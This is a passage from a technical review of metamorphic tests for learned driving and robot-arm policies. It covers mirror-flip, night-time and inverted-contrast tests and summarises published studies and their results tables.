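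| Recordings | Robot, first circuit | Robot, second circuit | Simulated car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving (false alarms) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Departures after image filters or simulated weather | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Departures with a badly trained network | 100% | 100% | 43% |

On the robot, the flip detected more of these departures than mild darkening, contrast, noise or blur. The flip is not always the most sensitive test, though. On the simulated car with badly trained networks, it detected only 43 per cent of the departures, while the contrast relation detected 88 per cent. The false alarms on the second circuit may have occurred because the alarm level was set on the first circuit, and the second has broken lines, an extra line on the inside and four bends in the same direction.

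A large non-reversing part on scattered frames can come from a network that is erratic rather than biased towards one side. Ayerdi and colleagues made badly trained networks by changing the learning rate, adding noise to the training images or giving some images random steering angles. None of these faults favours one side, yet all of them produced large non-reversing parts.

### Policies with random outputs

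Some policies draw their output at random from a range of sensible actions, so two runs on the same frame differ even without a flip. *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing* tests YNet, a pedestrian-prediction program that returns 20 possible paths per run. Eight runs on the original map show how much the sets of paths normally vary. A run on the mirrored map counts as a violation if its paths differ from the mirrored original paths by significantly more than this normal variation, at the 5 per cent level.

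For predictions 4.8 seconds ahead, about 61 per cent of comparisons were violations when the map was mirrored along one axis and 62 per cent along the other. For predictions 30 seconds ahead, the rate was 33.6 per cent for both axes. A perfectly symmetric program should produce violations in roughly 5 per cent of comparisons, so YNet treats left and right differently. The practical harm is smaller than the violation rates suggest, because the error of the best of the 20 paths changed significantly in only about 27 per cent of comparisons in the short-term test.

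### Mirroring the pose of a robot arm

A steering angle is one number, and mirroring it takes one change of sign. A robot hand has a position and an orientation in three dimensions, and only some of the numbers that describe them should change. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MirrorDuo*, give the rule. Let X be the 4 × 4 matrix that holds the hand's rotation and position as measured from the camera, with the first axis pointing sideways across the image. The mirrored pose is

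X* = E X E, where E = diag(−1, 1, 1, 1)

The first E reflects the hand to the other side of the picture. On its own, it would turn the hand's right-handed axes into left-handed ones, which no rotation of a real gripper can produce. The second E reflects the hand's own axes, which makes them right-handed again, so the gripper can take the resulting pose.

Mirroring reverses sideways movement but leaves movement up, down, forwards and backwards unchanged. Rotation about the sideways axis also stays the same, while rotation about the other two axes reverses. For example, if the hand moves 3 cm right and 2 cm away from the camera while turning 20 degrees clockwise about the vertical axis of the picture, its mirrored counterpart moves 3 cm left and 2 cm away while turning 20 degrees anticlockwise. The command to open or close the gripper doesn't change.

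The rule requires the camera's position, which many recordings lack. Zhuang and colleagues avoid needing it by measuring each pose from the hand's starting pose. The starting pose must then look almost the same after mirroring, or the mirrored movement would begin from a different grip. They ensure this with a fixed rotation that lines up the hand's sideways axis with the direction of the flip. If the camera is off-centre, they also shift the picture until the hand lies on the line around which the picture is flipped.

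### Two early examples

Researchers noticed one-sided policies before they had a standard test for them. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) studied a controller for the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. Reversing the signs of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity should swap the two actions. They approximated the controller with a small decision tree, which did not have this symmetry. They suggest this is probably because the pole usually begins by falling to the left in the simulation, so the controller mainly learned to stop falls to that side. They warn that it may do worse if the pole first falls to the right.

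The controller was not a neural network, and Bastani and colleagues inferred the asymmetry from the tree instead of running the controller on mirrored states. But they also checked the tree-based conclusions about symmetry against the controller itself, and the two agreed. The case shows that a one-sided starting condition is enough to make a policy one-sided, even when the task's physics is symmetric.

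The other example is Pong. In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on the ordinary game, then trained a second network on altered versions, including one flipped left to right. The second network could use the first network's layers, which stayed frozen. For the flipped game, it reused the two convolutional layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, which combines the locations of the ball and paddles, because the flip had moved them.

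This study examined further training, so it gives no score for an unchanged network on a flipped screen. It does suggest that such a network would fail in the layers after the convolutional ones. A convolutional filter works the same way anywhere in the picture, but later layers can attach a separate weight to each location, and those weights may not have been trained for a ball or a lane on the unfamiliar side. The network can therefore recognise the objects in a mirrored frame and still choose the wrong action.

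The expected action in Pong also differs from the one for steering, because the paddles move up and down. Flipping the screen left to right should leave the action unchanged, while turning it upside down should swap up and down.

### Why a flipped picture is not neutral

Flipped frames differ from real ones in ways unrelated to geometry, although the mirror relation treats a flipped frame as a frame from another possible road. Writing on signs runs backwards, and traffic that kept to the right now keeps to the left. In a robot's camera view, a cable or bracket on one side of the wrist appears on the other, which matches no existing robot.

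*Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how much information a picture contains about whether it has been flipped. The paper calls a collection of pictures visually chiral if some pictures are more common in it than their mirror images. This does not depend only on the shapes of the objects. A hand differs from its mirror image, but left and right hands appear about equally often in photographs. Conversely, a symmetric object makes a collection chiral if photographers always stand on the same side of it. Oncoming cars make driving footage chiral because they always pass on the same side.

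To measure it, Lin and colleagues trained a network to tell flipped photographs from originals, using 700,000 pictures of people from Instagram. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Preparation of the pictures | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on a second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Shrunk to a fixed size | 92% | 57% |
| Cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Cropped at random, no text | 74% | 55% |

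Without the text, the network still used cues such as shirt collars, whose buttons sit on a particular side, and the way people hold guitars. The low scores on the second collection show that many of these cues were specific to one source of pictures. Many shortcuts in driving data are also specific to one source.

Part of the 92 per cent came from traces that people can't see. Most camera sensors record one colour at each pixel, in a repeating pattern, and software fills in the other two. JPEG compression then leaves further marks, especially near the edges of the picture. Lin and colleagues showed that either process alone can reveal a flip. Random cropping hides the traces if only one process was used, but not if both were.

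Flipping a stored image can give a different result from filming a mirrored scene, because the camera processes the image after the light arrives. If x is the raw image, M is the flip and J is the camera's processing, a camera in a mirrored world would record J(Mx), while flipping a stored file gives M(Jx). If the two differ, the flipped file contains a pattern that no camera would produce. Testers with access to the raw sensor data can avoid the problem by flipping it before processing. A simulator that passes uncompressed frames directly to the policy does not produce these particular traces.

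A network that can detect a flip does not necessarily steer differently because of it. Lin and colleagues trained their network specifically to find signs of flipping, whereas training a network to steer does little to make it sensitive to JPEG artefacts at the edge of an image. A tester can still use their method to prepare a mirror test, by training a similar detector on the policy's own training frames. If the detector's accuracy is near 50 per cent, it found no reliable difference between flipped and original frames, so a failure by the policy is harder to blame on unnatural-looking images. If its accuracy is high, a map of the regions that revealed the flip shows the tester what to mask or crop.

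### Robot arms trained on one side of the table

Zhuang and colleagues ran the most direct test of mirrored behaviour in robots. In simulation, they trained policies on 200 demonstrations in which all the objects lay on one half of a table, then tested them with the arrangement mirrored to the other half. One task was to fit a square nut onto a peg and the other was to load a coffee machine. They moved the objects instead of flipping the frames, so the robot itself kept its normal appearance. (Tests that place a physical mirror in the scene, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, ask whether a robot confuses reflections with real objects, which is a different question.)

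Two of the three policies below are diffusion policies, which start from a random action and refine it step by step. Zhuang and colleagues built the symmetry into the network of one of them. The third policy, BC-RNN, is a network with memory, trained to copy the demonstrated actions. "Mirrored data" means that the training set also included flipped copies of the demonstrations, with poses mirrored by the rule above. The numbers are success rates in per cent.

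| Policy and training | Nut, original | Nut, mirrored | Coffee, original | Coffee, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric network, no mirrored data | 92 | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Symmetric network, mirrored data | 90 | 54 | 67 | 26 |
| Ordinary diffusion policy, mirrored data | 86 | 46 | 66 | 21 |
| The same, with two aids to robust vision | 95 | 93 | 62 | 33 |
| BC-RNN, mirrored data | 71 | 3 | 50 | 0 |

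Surprisingly, the network in the first row never succeeded on the mirrored side, even though it was symmetric by design at every refinement step. If the images and the half-finished action were mirrored, its prediction was mirrored too. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the failure to random noise. At each step, a diffusion policy removes the noise that the network predicts and adds a little fresh noise. In a mirrored scene, the fresh noise is a new draw rather than the mirror image of the noise in the original scene, so the finished actions need not mirror each other.

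This noise explains differences between single runs, but it can't fully explain a fall from 92 per cent to zero. It follows a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so every draw is exactly as likely as its mirror image. Given exactly mirrored inputs, the policy should therefore produce mirrored actions in the same proportions and succeed about as often.

One possible explanation is that the camera's view of the mirrored scene is not an exact flip of the original, because a part on the right-hand side of the robot's wrist stays on the right when the objects move to the left. Tests with the camera moved back, which brings the equally lopsided elbow and shoulder into view, support this explanation. On the nut task, the best diffusion policy then lost about 30 points on the mirrored side, and the other two fell below 20 per cent, even though all three had trained on mirrored data.

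The other candidate is a part of the software outside the symmetric network, such as the step that rescales the actions. The second row of the table supports this explanation. Adding mirrored demonstrations raised success on the nut task from 0 to 54 per cent. In an exactly symmetric system, it should have changed nothing, because a mirrored demonstration contributes the same average training signal as the original.

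Tests on a real arm gave similar results. The arm had to pick up a plush toy on the right and drop it in a bin on the left. Zhuang and colleagues ran 30 trials in each condition. Without mirrored data, the symmetric network succeeded in 76.7 per cent of trials on the original arrangement and the ordinary diffusion policy in 83.3 per cent, but both scored zero on the mirrored arrangement. Five real demonstrations on the other side then raised the symmetric network to 73.3 per cent but the ordinary policy to only 3.3 per cent. With mirrored training data, the ordinary policy scored 20 per cent before the five demonstrations and 83.3 per cent after.

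The symmetric network's jump from 0 to 73.3 per cent suggests that it already contained most of what the mirrored task required, which the zero alone would not have shown. Mirroring also put the objects in positions that no demonstration had used, so the ordinary policy may have scored zero because the positions were new rather than because left and right were swapped. Moving the objects by the same distance without mirroring them would help to separate these explanations.

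### Driving on the other side of the road

Countries that drive on the left offer a natural version of the mirror test. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) trained one version of PilotNet on American recordings and another on the same recordings flipped left to right, then tested both on Australian highways. They also trained each version further on Australian frames selected from about five hours of driving.

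If a network trained on flipped frames learns to return −p(x) for the flipped frame Mx, it has learned the wrapped policy q. Using it in Australia is like flipping the Australian frame so that traffic keeps to the right, running the American network and reversing its output. Training on flipped frames should therefore help, or at least do little harm.

| Training | Mean squared error, PilotNet | Mean squared error, ResNet |
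|---|---|---|
| American data | 343.59 | 359.57 |
| Flipped American data | 930.03 | 824.27 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Flipped American, then Australian | 3.51 | 3.88 |

Training on flipped images substantially increased the error for both PilotNet and ResNet, a deeper network. PilotNet's typical error rose from about 19 degrees to about 30. Mehraban and colleagues attribute this to mirrored signs and other features that look wrong when flipped. A simpler explanation may be that the steering angles were not reversed, since the paper describes flipping the images but does not mention changing the angles. If the angles kept their original signs, the networks would have learned to steer the wrong way. Consistent with this, a line fitted to PilotNet's predictions against the true angles sloped downwards more steeply after training on flipped data, at −0.47 compared with −0.18.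 ResNet's reported correlation went from 0.12 to −0.55.

The better results after Australian training don't rule out this mistake, because a network that steers the wrong way can still have useful features for finding the lane, and further training can correct the steering direction. The study is weak evidence about symmetry anyway, because the network trained on unflipped American data also failed badly in Australia, where the cameras and roads were different as well as the side of the road.

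In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) mirrored maps instead of pictures. Their policies receive the positions of lanes, road edges and nearby vehicles as numbers, so there is no text to reverse and no camera processing to leave traces. They trained one policy on human driving in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and another on driving in Singapore, where it keeps left. The table shows how often the simulated cars reached their goals within nine seconds.

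| Policy trained in | Own city | Other city | Other city, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.77% | 42.25% | 43.96% |
| Singapore | 55.49% | 36.67% | 38.20% |

Mirroring the foreign city made its traffic keep to the familiar side, but it recovered only 1.7 of the 13.5 points the Boston policy had lost and 1.5 of the 18.8 points the Singapore policy had lost. With 800 test scenarios per city, gains this small could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the side of the road traffic drives on explains little of the loss, and that differences in road layout, junctions, lane widths and traffic density matter more.

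The policies had nevertheless learned which side to drive on. In one Boston scene, the cars controlled by the Singapore policy kept to the left, and two of them collided head-on after 3.6 seconds. Measuring how much this habit worsens their driving would require running each policy in a mirrored copy of its own city, where only left and right have changed. Wang and colleagues report no such run. Their table compares two cities that differ in many ways, so it shows that mirroring does not make a foreign city familiar, but not how well either policy would drive in a mirror image of its training city.

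## The night-time test

The night-time test compares a network's steering on the same stretch of road in daylight and in the dark. The lane-keeping law gives the same steering angle for both (whether the car should also slow down is a separate prediction). But darkness hides parts of the road as well as the scenery, so a network with a sound rule can still fail. The test's usefulness also depends heavily on how the tester obtains the night images.

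### What night changes in the image

By day, the sun and sky light the whole scene. At night, the headlights light a cone of road and everything beyond it goes dark, including the horizon, hills and distant trees. This helps the tester because a network that steers by the skyline loses its cue. Lane markings close to the car stay visible and may stand out more than by day, because road paint often contains glass beads that reflect light back towards the headlights.

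Darkness affects some of the rule's inputs more than others, because the network can read the offset from the nearest few metres of lane but needs a longer view to recognise a bend. A lane with radius R departs from a straight line by about s²/2R over a distance s. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m, that is 1.6 m over 40 m but only 0.4 m over 20 m. A network that normally looks 40 m ahead may therefore steer late on an unlit road, even if its rule is sound.

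The camera adds further changes. In *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs*, Punnappurath, Abuolaim and colleagues (2022) explain that little light reaches the sensor at night, so the camera amplifies the signal and the noise with it. They model the noise in a pixel of true brightness I as random, with variance β₁I + β₂, which gives

signal-to-noise ratio = I/√(β₁I + β₂)

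With illustrative values of β₁ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.0001, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 7 at a brightness of 0.5 to 2 at a brightness of 0.05. At the lower ratio, noise can hide a worn lane marking.

Cameras also use longer exposures at night, which blur the image. A car travelling at 20 m/s moves 0.4 m during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. On a straight road, lane lines smear along their own length and stay in position, while posts and signs smear outwards. Blur therefore damages roadside cues more than it damages lane lines.

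At night, lamps and their glare can be brighter than anything on the road. *Fast Recurrent Fully Convolutional Networks for Direct Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2017) describes night drives with a small vehicle. A steering network modelled on NVIDIA's kept missing the edge of the path and steered towards flashlights that the testers shone at the vehicle, as a network would if it steered by the brightest thing in view. A second network, with a memory of earlier frames, also followed the light at first but corrected itself once it neared an edge it could detect. The paper gives no counts for these drives, so they only illustrate the problem.

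### Headlights that move with the car

The patch of road lit by the headlights stays in nearly the same place in the image wherever the car is in its lane. The edge of the patch can look like a landmark, although it moves with the car. In 2020, this caused a fault in openpilot, a driver-assistance system. Drivers complained that openpilot crossed the inner lane line in long, sweeping bends at night.

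The developers had trained openpilot's network on paths that a separate program calculated from recorded drives, partly by tracking distinctive points from frame to frame. On dark roads with a long, unbroken line, the program chose points at the edge of the headlight beam. Because it had little else to track, its estimate of the car's motion was consistently biased towards the inside of the bend, and the network learned the same bias. The developers improved the tracking and retrained the network, which resolved the complaints.

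The network had learned its labels correctly, but the labels were wrong, so this fault was not a shortcut. The mirror test would probably have missed it, because cutting left-hand bends to the left and right-hand bends to the right satisfies the mirror relation. Comparing the same bend by day and by night would have exposed it.

A similar fault appeared in 2019, when openpilot sometimes left clearly marked lanes in strong sun. Sunlight reflected off the car's bonnet as a white patch, which the labelling software wrongly labelled as a lane marking, so the network learned to predict a line down the middle of the lane. A tester who finds that steering changes with the light should therefore check the training labels as well as the network.

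### Darkening a daytime image

The cheapest way to make a night input is to apply one formula to every pixel of a daytime image. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, did this for six driving policies. For a grey pixel with a brightness between 0 and 1, and leaving out a blue tint, their formula is

new brightness = 0.45 × brightness^2.2 + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.027. A white line at 0.9 falls to 0.36, a grey road at 0.5 to 0.10 and a shaded hedge at 0.2 to 0.013, which is only half the size of the noise. The line was 1.8 times as bright as the road and is now 3.6 times as bright. The added noise matters, because simply multiplying an image by a constant shrinks its signal and noise together and leaves their ratio unchanged.

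The formula doesn't account for where light comes from. It adds no headlight beams or lit lamps, keeps the sun's shadows and leaves the sky brighter than the road. An independent object detector still found the pedestrian in 89.9 per cent of the darkened frames, so a policy's poor reaction to them usually can't be blamed on the pedestrian being too dark to detect. Most of the scenery also stays recognisable, which makes uniform darkening a weak test for a network that steers by the scenery.

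Yang and colleagues measured how far the policy's planned path for the next 2.5 seconds moved when they darkened the input and when they erased a nearby pedestrian. In the table, a ratio below 1 means that darkening moved the path further than erasing the pedestrian did.

| Policy | Pedestrian effect ÷ darkening effect | Planned speed when darkened | Distance from pedestrian when darkened |
|---|---|---|---|
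| DiffusionDrive | 0.23 | +37% | −0.37 m |
| LTF | 0.23 | +12% | −0.24 m |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.47 | −8% | +0.15 m |
| SimLingo | 0.23 | +16% | −0.47 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.44 | −0.3% | +0.005 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.25 | −2% | +0.03 m |

In the dark, three policies planned to drive faster and closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2 slowed down, and it is the only one of the six that also uses lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light. The ratios are low partly because these policies barely react to pedestrians. They also combine speed with steering. At 10 m/s, a plan that is 12 per cent faster shifts the planned positions by an average of 1.5 m over 2.5 seconds without any change in direction. A tester who wants to check the steering rule has to compare the steering angles separately.

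### Translating day into night with a generative model

An image generator can add the lit lamps and black skies that darkening an image leaves out, but it can also add objects that were never there. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) attributes this to how the generators are trained. Developers usually train them without matched pairs of images, using a second network that checks whether the result looks like night. Lights are an easy sign of night, so the generator learns to add headlights, tail lights and traffic signals to the background.

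Li and colleagues measured the damage by training object detectors on daytime images plus translated ones and testing them on real night images. They scored the detectors by average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training images | All objects | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 13.75 | 8.28 |
| Day, plus night images from InstructPix2Pix | 10.84 | 3.45 |
| Day, plus night images from CycleGAN | 13.16 | 4.60 |
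| Day, plus night images from their new method | 17.40 | 8.55 |
| Real night only | 17.86 | 11.93 |

Their new method penalises invented objects. All ten older methods they tried made traffic light detection worse than training on daytime images alone. One of these, InstructPix2Pix, is the editor that Liang and colleagues used to change the time of day in their driving tests. The table measures harm in training, so it doesn't show how many policy tests invented lights would spoil. But a policy would be right to brake for an invented red light.

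Generators can also leave signs of daytime in their night images. In *Sun Off, Lights On*, Tzevelekakis, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found leftover daylight, pale blue skies and unlit vehicle lamps in CycleGAN's output. ControlNet made better skies but left street lamps off, added a violet tint and changed surface textures.

For a steering test, the worst error an image generator can make is to change the road itself, because the expected steering angle then changes too. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) gives examples of generators that widened a road, added a junction or turned a straight road to the left. The paper's filter uses a segmentation network to mark the road in the original and generated images, then discards any pair whose road areas score below 0.9 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. One of the paper's generation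 methods avoids the problem by repainting only the surroundings, but in a night-time test that would leave a daylit road under a black sky.

### Rendering the night in a simulator

A simulator can show the same road from exactly the same position by day and by night, but its lighting can be unrealistic. *ISETHDR* (2024) describes one of the more careful attempts at realistic lighting, with measured colour spectra for street lamps and headlights and an adjustable beam angle for each lamp. Many simulators use much simpler lights.

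Tzevelekakis and colleagues rendered night-time versions of real daytime photographs. Their software estimates the 3D shape of the scene, removes the sun, switches on some of the lamps and traces the light rays. It could not estimate shiny materials reliably, so they treated every surface as matt. Matt surfaces scatter light in all directions, so the images lack the glare of a wet road and the extra brightness of reflective paint.

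Rendering can cause a failure even without darkness. *Cam2Sim* (2026) reports that a driving network failed every run of an urban route in a standard simulator, but completed every run when the simulator showed images reconstructed from real recordings. A tester should therefore run the simulated route in daylight first. If the network fails in daylight too, its failure at night can't be attributed to darkness.

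### Real recordings and matched pairs

Real night recordings accurately capture headlights, noise, blur and glare. But the car is never in quite the same place on two drives, and the correct steering angle under the lane-keeping law depends on its position. With a gain of 0.1 rad per metre, a car that is 1 m further left at night should steer 0.1 rad, or nearly 6 degrees, further to the right. A tester who expected the day and night angles to match would wrongly record a failure.

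*ACDC* (2021) pairs night images with daytime images from the same route by matching their GPS positions. The matches are accurate only to within metres, so the pairs are suitable for comparing views of a street but not steering angles.

In *DarkDriving*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the error to a few centimetres. They worked on a closed 69-acre test field, where they could park cars in the same places by day and by night. A person drove each route once at about 9 mph, slowly enough to avoid blur. The car then followed that route automatically in daylight and again in the dark, using lidar and a detailed map to find its position. The camera took ten frames per second by day but only six at night, to allow longer exposures. Software paired day and night frames whose positions differed by no more than 5 cm, and four people removed pairs with misalignments or with objects that appeared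 in only one frame, leaving 9,538 of the 13,811 pairs.

At 5 cm, the law accounts for a steering difference of only 0.005 rad, or 0.3 degrees, so a larger change needs another explanation. The pairs are limited to nearly empty roads, and they don't suit networks with a memory because the matching breaks up the order of the frames.

Wang and colleagues used the pairs to study car detection rather than steering. A general-purpose detector scored 0.316 out of 1 on the night images. Further training on daytime images from the test field lowered its score to 0.166. The score rose to 0.550 when another network brightened the night images first, which suggests that the dark images still contained much of the information the detector needed. However, the team randomly split the images from each drive between training and test sets, so the brightening network may have learned what the test field looks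 like by day.

### How night combines with other changes

The most detailed closed-loop results come from Mallak and Maalouf's *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026). They describe each driving environment by five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather (dry, rain or snow), the time (day or night) and the other road users (cars or animals). Most of their networks learned to drive on rural roads on dry summer days with other cars on the road. Mallak and Maalouf then changed one, two or three factors and ran 100 episodes in each condition. An episode lasts 200 steps, or just under 7 seconds, and counts as a success if the car doesn't leave the road, collide or otherwise end the run early.

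The runs took place in VISTA, a simulator that Amini, Wang and colleagues built from real recordings (*VISTA 2.0*, 2021). It takes the recorded frame nearest to the virtual car, projects it into three dimensions and redraws it from the virtual car's position. Its night images are therefore real, but the headlights in them belong to the car that made the recording. If the virtual car drifts to the left, the lit patch shifts to the right in its view, whereas real headlights would have moved with the car. A network trained on such images could use the patch to find its way back to the recorded path.

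Going from day to night reduced success by 31.00 per cent on average, almost the same as going from rural to urban roads (31.15 per cent). Success fell by 10.27 per cent when animals replaced cars and by 6.86 per cent in rain. The next table gives success rates in per cent for five of the policies, all of which scored 100 per cent, or close to it, in their training conditions.

| Policy | Average over new conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
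|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer | 57.2 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| With DINO features | 84.0 | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 |
| With CLIP features | 86.4 | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 |
| With BLIP-2 features | 88.5 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The convolutional network lost nearly 60 points after one change and almost nothing after that. Giving the vision transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average to 49.2 per cent.

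The effects of separate changes don't simply add up. Night and urban roads together removed 28.6 per cent of successes, slightly less than either change alone. If each had independently removed 31 per cent, the combined loss would have been about 52 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting restores some of the edges that darkness hides.

Season had the opposite effect. Performance fell by 81.0 per cent when the test moved from spring to summer and from day to night, and by 68.8 per cent when it moved from autumn to summer and from day to night. The amount of training data may partly explain this. The spring networks that the paper describes learned from five recorded drives and the autumn networks from one, compared with 14 for most of the summer networks. Mallak and Maalouf show the combinations of night and weather only in charts, and they conclude that season, not weather,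 makes night especially harmful.

The study also matches the five factors between day and night conditions, but the day and night recordings can come from different roads. The policy with BLIP-2 features succeeded in 92.1 per cent of rural night runs, 60.6 per cent of urban day runs and 84.8 per cent of urban night runs. City lighting can't easily explain why it drove so much better in the city by night than by day. The daytime route may have been harder, and a similar difference between routes could have affected the 31 per cent figure.

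### Pretrained features and the weak link

DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large image networks that other researchers trained on general collections of pictures. Mallak and Maalouf kept them frozen and trained a small vision transformer, the policy head, to turn their features into driving commands. The policies with these features did far better than the transformer without them, although all were trained in the same driving conditions. This suggests that the main problem at night is perception, since an ordinary network may have a usable steering rule but fail to find the lane in a dark image.

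The comparison doesn't prove this, because each set of features came with a newly trained head, which may have learned a different steering rule as well as receiving better information. Better features could also improve a shortcut. If a network recognises a hedge equally well by day and by night, it can steer by the hedge in both, and its success rate will rise just as it would if it steered by the lane. The large networks had probably been trained on many night pictures too, so such pictures were new only to the head.

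Matched pairs of day and night frames would allow a cleaner experiment. The tester could keep one trained head and replace the night frame's features with those from the matching daytime frame. If the steering returned to its daytime value, the fault would be in the features.

Pretraining also makes a policy slower to run. The policy with BLIP-2 features took about 2.4 seconds per frame, and a car at 10 m/s travels 24 m in that time. Pretraining doesn't guarantee steady behaviour in the dark either. Three of the policies that Yang and colleagues tested on darkened images, SimLingo, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, build on pretrained vision-language models. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 hardly changed their planned speed, but SimLingo planned to drive 16 per cent faster. SimLingo was trained in a simulator but tested on real images, so darkness may not have been the only cause.

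## Inverted contrast and changed textures

A white lane line is brighter than the road by day and by night. The inverted-contrast test makes the line darker than the road, and the texture test covers the surfaces with new patterns. A network that follows the lane-keeping law should steer the same way in both tests as it does on the original images. But a network has to find the lane before it can apply any rule, and inversion can prevent it from finding the lane.

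### How inversion can erase a feature

The negative of an image replaces each brightness x, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with

x′ = 1 − x

In a colour image, the formula applies to red, green and blue separately, which also turns every hue into its opposite.

A filter with the weights (−1, +1) detects a step from dark to bright. On neighbouring pixels of 0.2 and 0.8, its response is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. Inverting the contrast changes the pixels to 0.8 and 0.2, and the response becomes −0.6. Many convolutional networks then apply a rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so the edge disappears from this filter's output. If the network also has the opposite filter, (+1, −1), that filter's response to the inverted pixels is 0.6, so the network still detects the edge.

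A lane line has two edges, and inverting the contrast can change which one a filter detects. In a row of pixels that crosses a line two pixels wide (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), the filter (−1, +1) responds at the line's left edge. In the negative it responds at the right edge, because the step from dark to bright is now there. A network that had only this filter would then place every line one line width too far right. With lines 0.15 m wide and a gain of 0.1 rad per metre, its steering would change by 0.015 rad, or just under 1 degree. A filter that spans a whole line, with weights of (−1, +2, −1), responds 1.2 at a one-pixel line of 0.8 on a road of 0.2. In the negative it responds −1.2 at the line, which the rectifier sets to zero, and 0.6 at the pixel on either side. The network loses the line if its later layers ignore these weaker signals. Inversion can therefore cause anything from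 a slight bias to a total failure, even in a network with a sound steering rule.

### Opposite filters in trained networks

Trained networks often learn pairs of filters that detect edges of opposite contrast. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) matched each filter in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, with the filter most unlike it. The two were often near-exact opposites. This pattern was absent in random filters and faded in AlexNet's deeper layers. They attribute it to the rectifier, which discards negative responses, so a network that needs both kinds of edge has to learn two filters.

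*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pairing among the edge filters of another classifier. Some units in that classifier's second layer combine both members of a pair and respond to an edge whichever side is dark. A companion article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), describes families of units that detect rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of one feature. Some units detect an edge with one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. For these units, shifting the hues by 180 degrees is equivalent to rotating the edge by 180 degrees. Inverting an image also swaps opposite hues, so another unit would respond instead if the family were complete, but Olah and colleagues found that some families lack a member.

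A network can also have both filters and still treat their outputs differently in later layers. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much this matters by building a first layer that ignores the direction of contrast. For each colour channel, their units compute

|weights · (patch − average brightness of patch)|

and then add the channels together. Inversion reverses the sign inside the bars, which the absolute value removes. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet with 200.

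| Network | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 32.7 |
| With edge units, CIFAR-10 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| Standard, Tiny ImageNet | 52.4 | 11.6 |
| With edge units, Tiny ImageNet | 44.1 | 42.5 |

The standard CIFAR-10 network contained some opposite pairs but still lost most of its accuracy on negatives. Changing only the first layer removed nearly all of that drop, so a network can fail on negatives because of its first layer, before it has combined any edges into objects. The edge units discard absolute colour and brightness as well as the direction of contrast, and the experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

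### Early results on negative images

In the first systematic tests, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained small networks on ordinary images and tested them on negatives (*On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*). They also asked ten people to classify the images of traffic signs.

| Classifier and images | Ordinary images | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
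| Network, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 34.7% |
| The same, with shifted and mirrored digits added to training | 99.3% | 12.4% |
| Network, CIFAR-10 photographs | 84.0% | 47.9% |
| Network, colour traffic signs | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| People, colour traffic signs | 98.5% | 97.3% |

These networks had at most nine layers, so the scores don't indicate how a current vision model would do, but the differences between the rows are more useful. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that the photographs fared best because birds and cars come in many colours, whereas a given traffic sign always looks much the same. If they are right, a lane-following network trained only on white lines and dark tarmac would have the same weakness as the traffic-sign network. Augmenting the training data with shifted and mirrored digits made the result on negatives worse, so robustness to one kind of alteration doesn't necessarily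 carry over to another.

### Training on nine classes and testing the tenth

A network that fails on negatives may be unable to separate shape from brightness, or its training may never have required it to. The failure alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Adding negatives of every class to the training data doesn't settle the question either, because the network might learn each digit twice, as unrelated white-on-black and black-on-white patterns.

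Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a network can learn to treat a digit and its negative as different things. They gave the negatives different labels from the originals, so that an inverted 3 counted as a 4. The network scored 99.5 per cent both on new ordinary digits and on new negatives under the changed labels.

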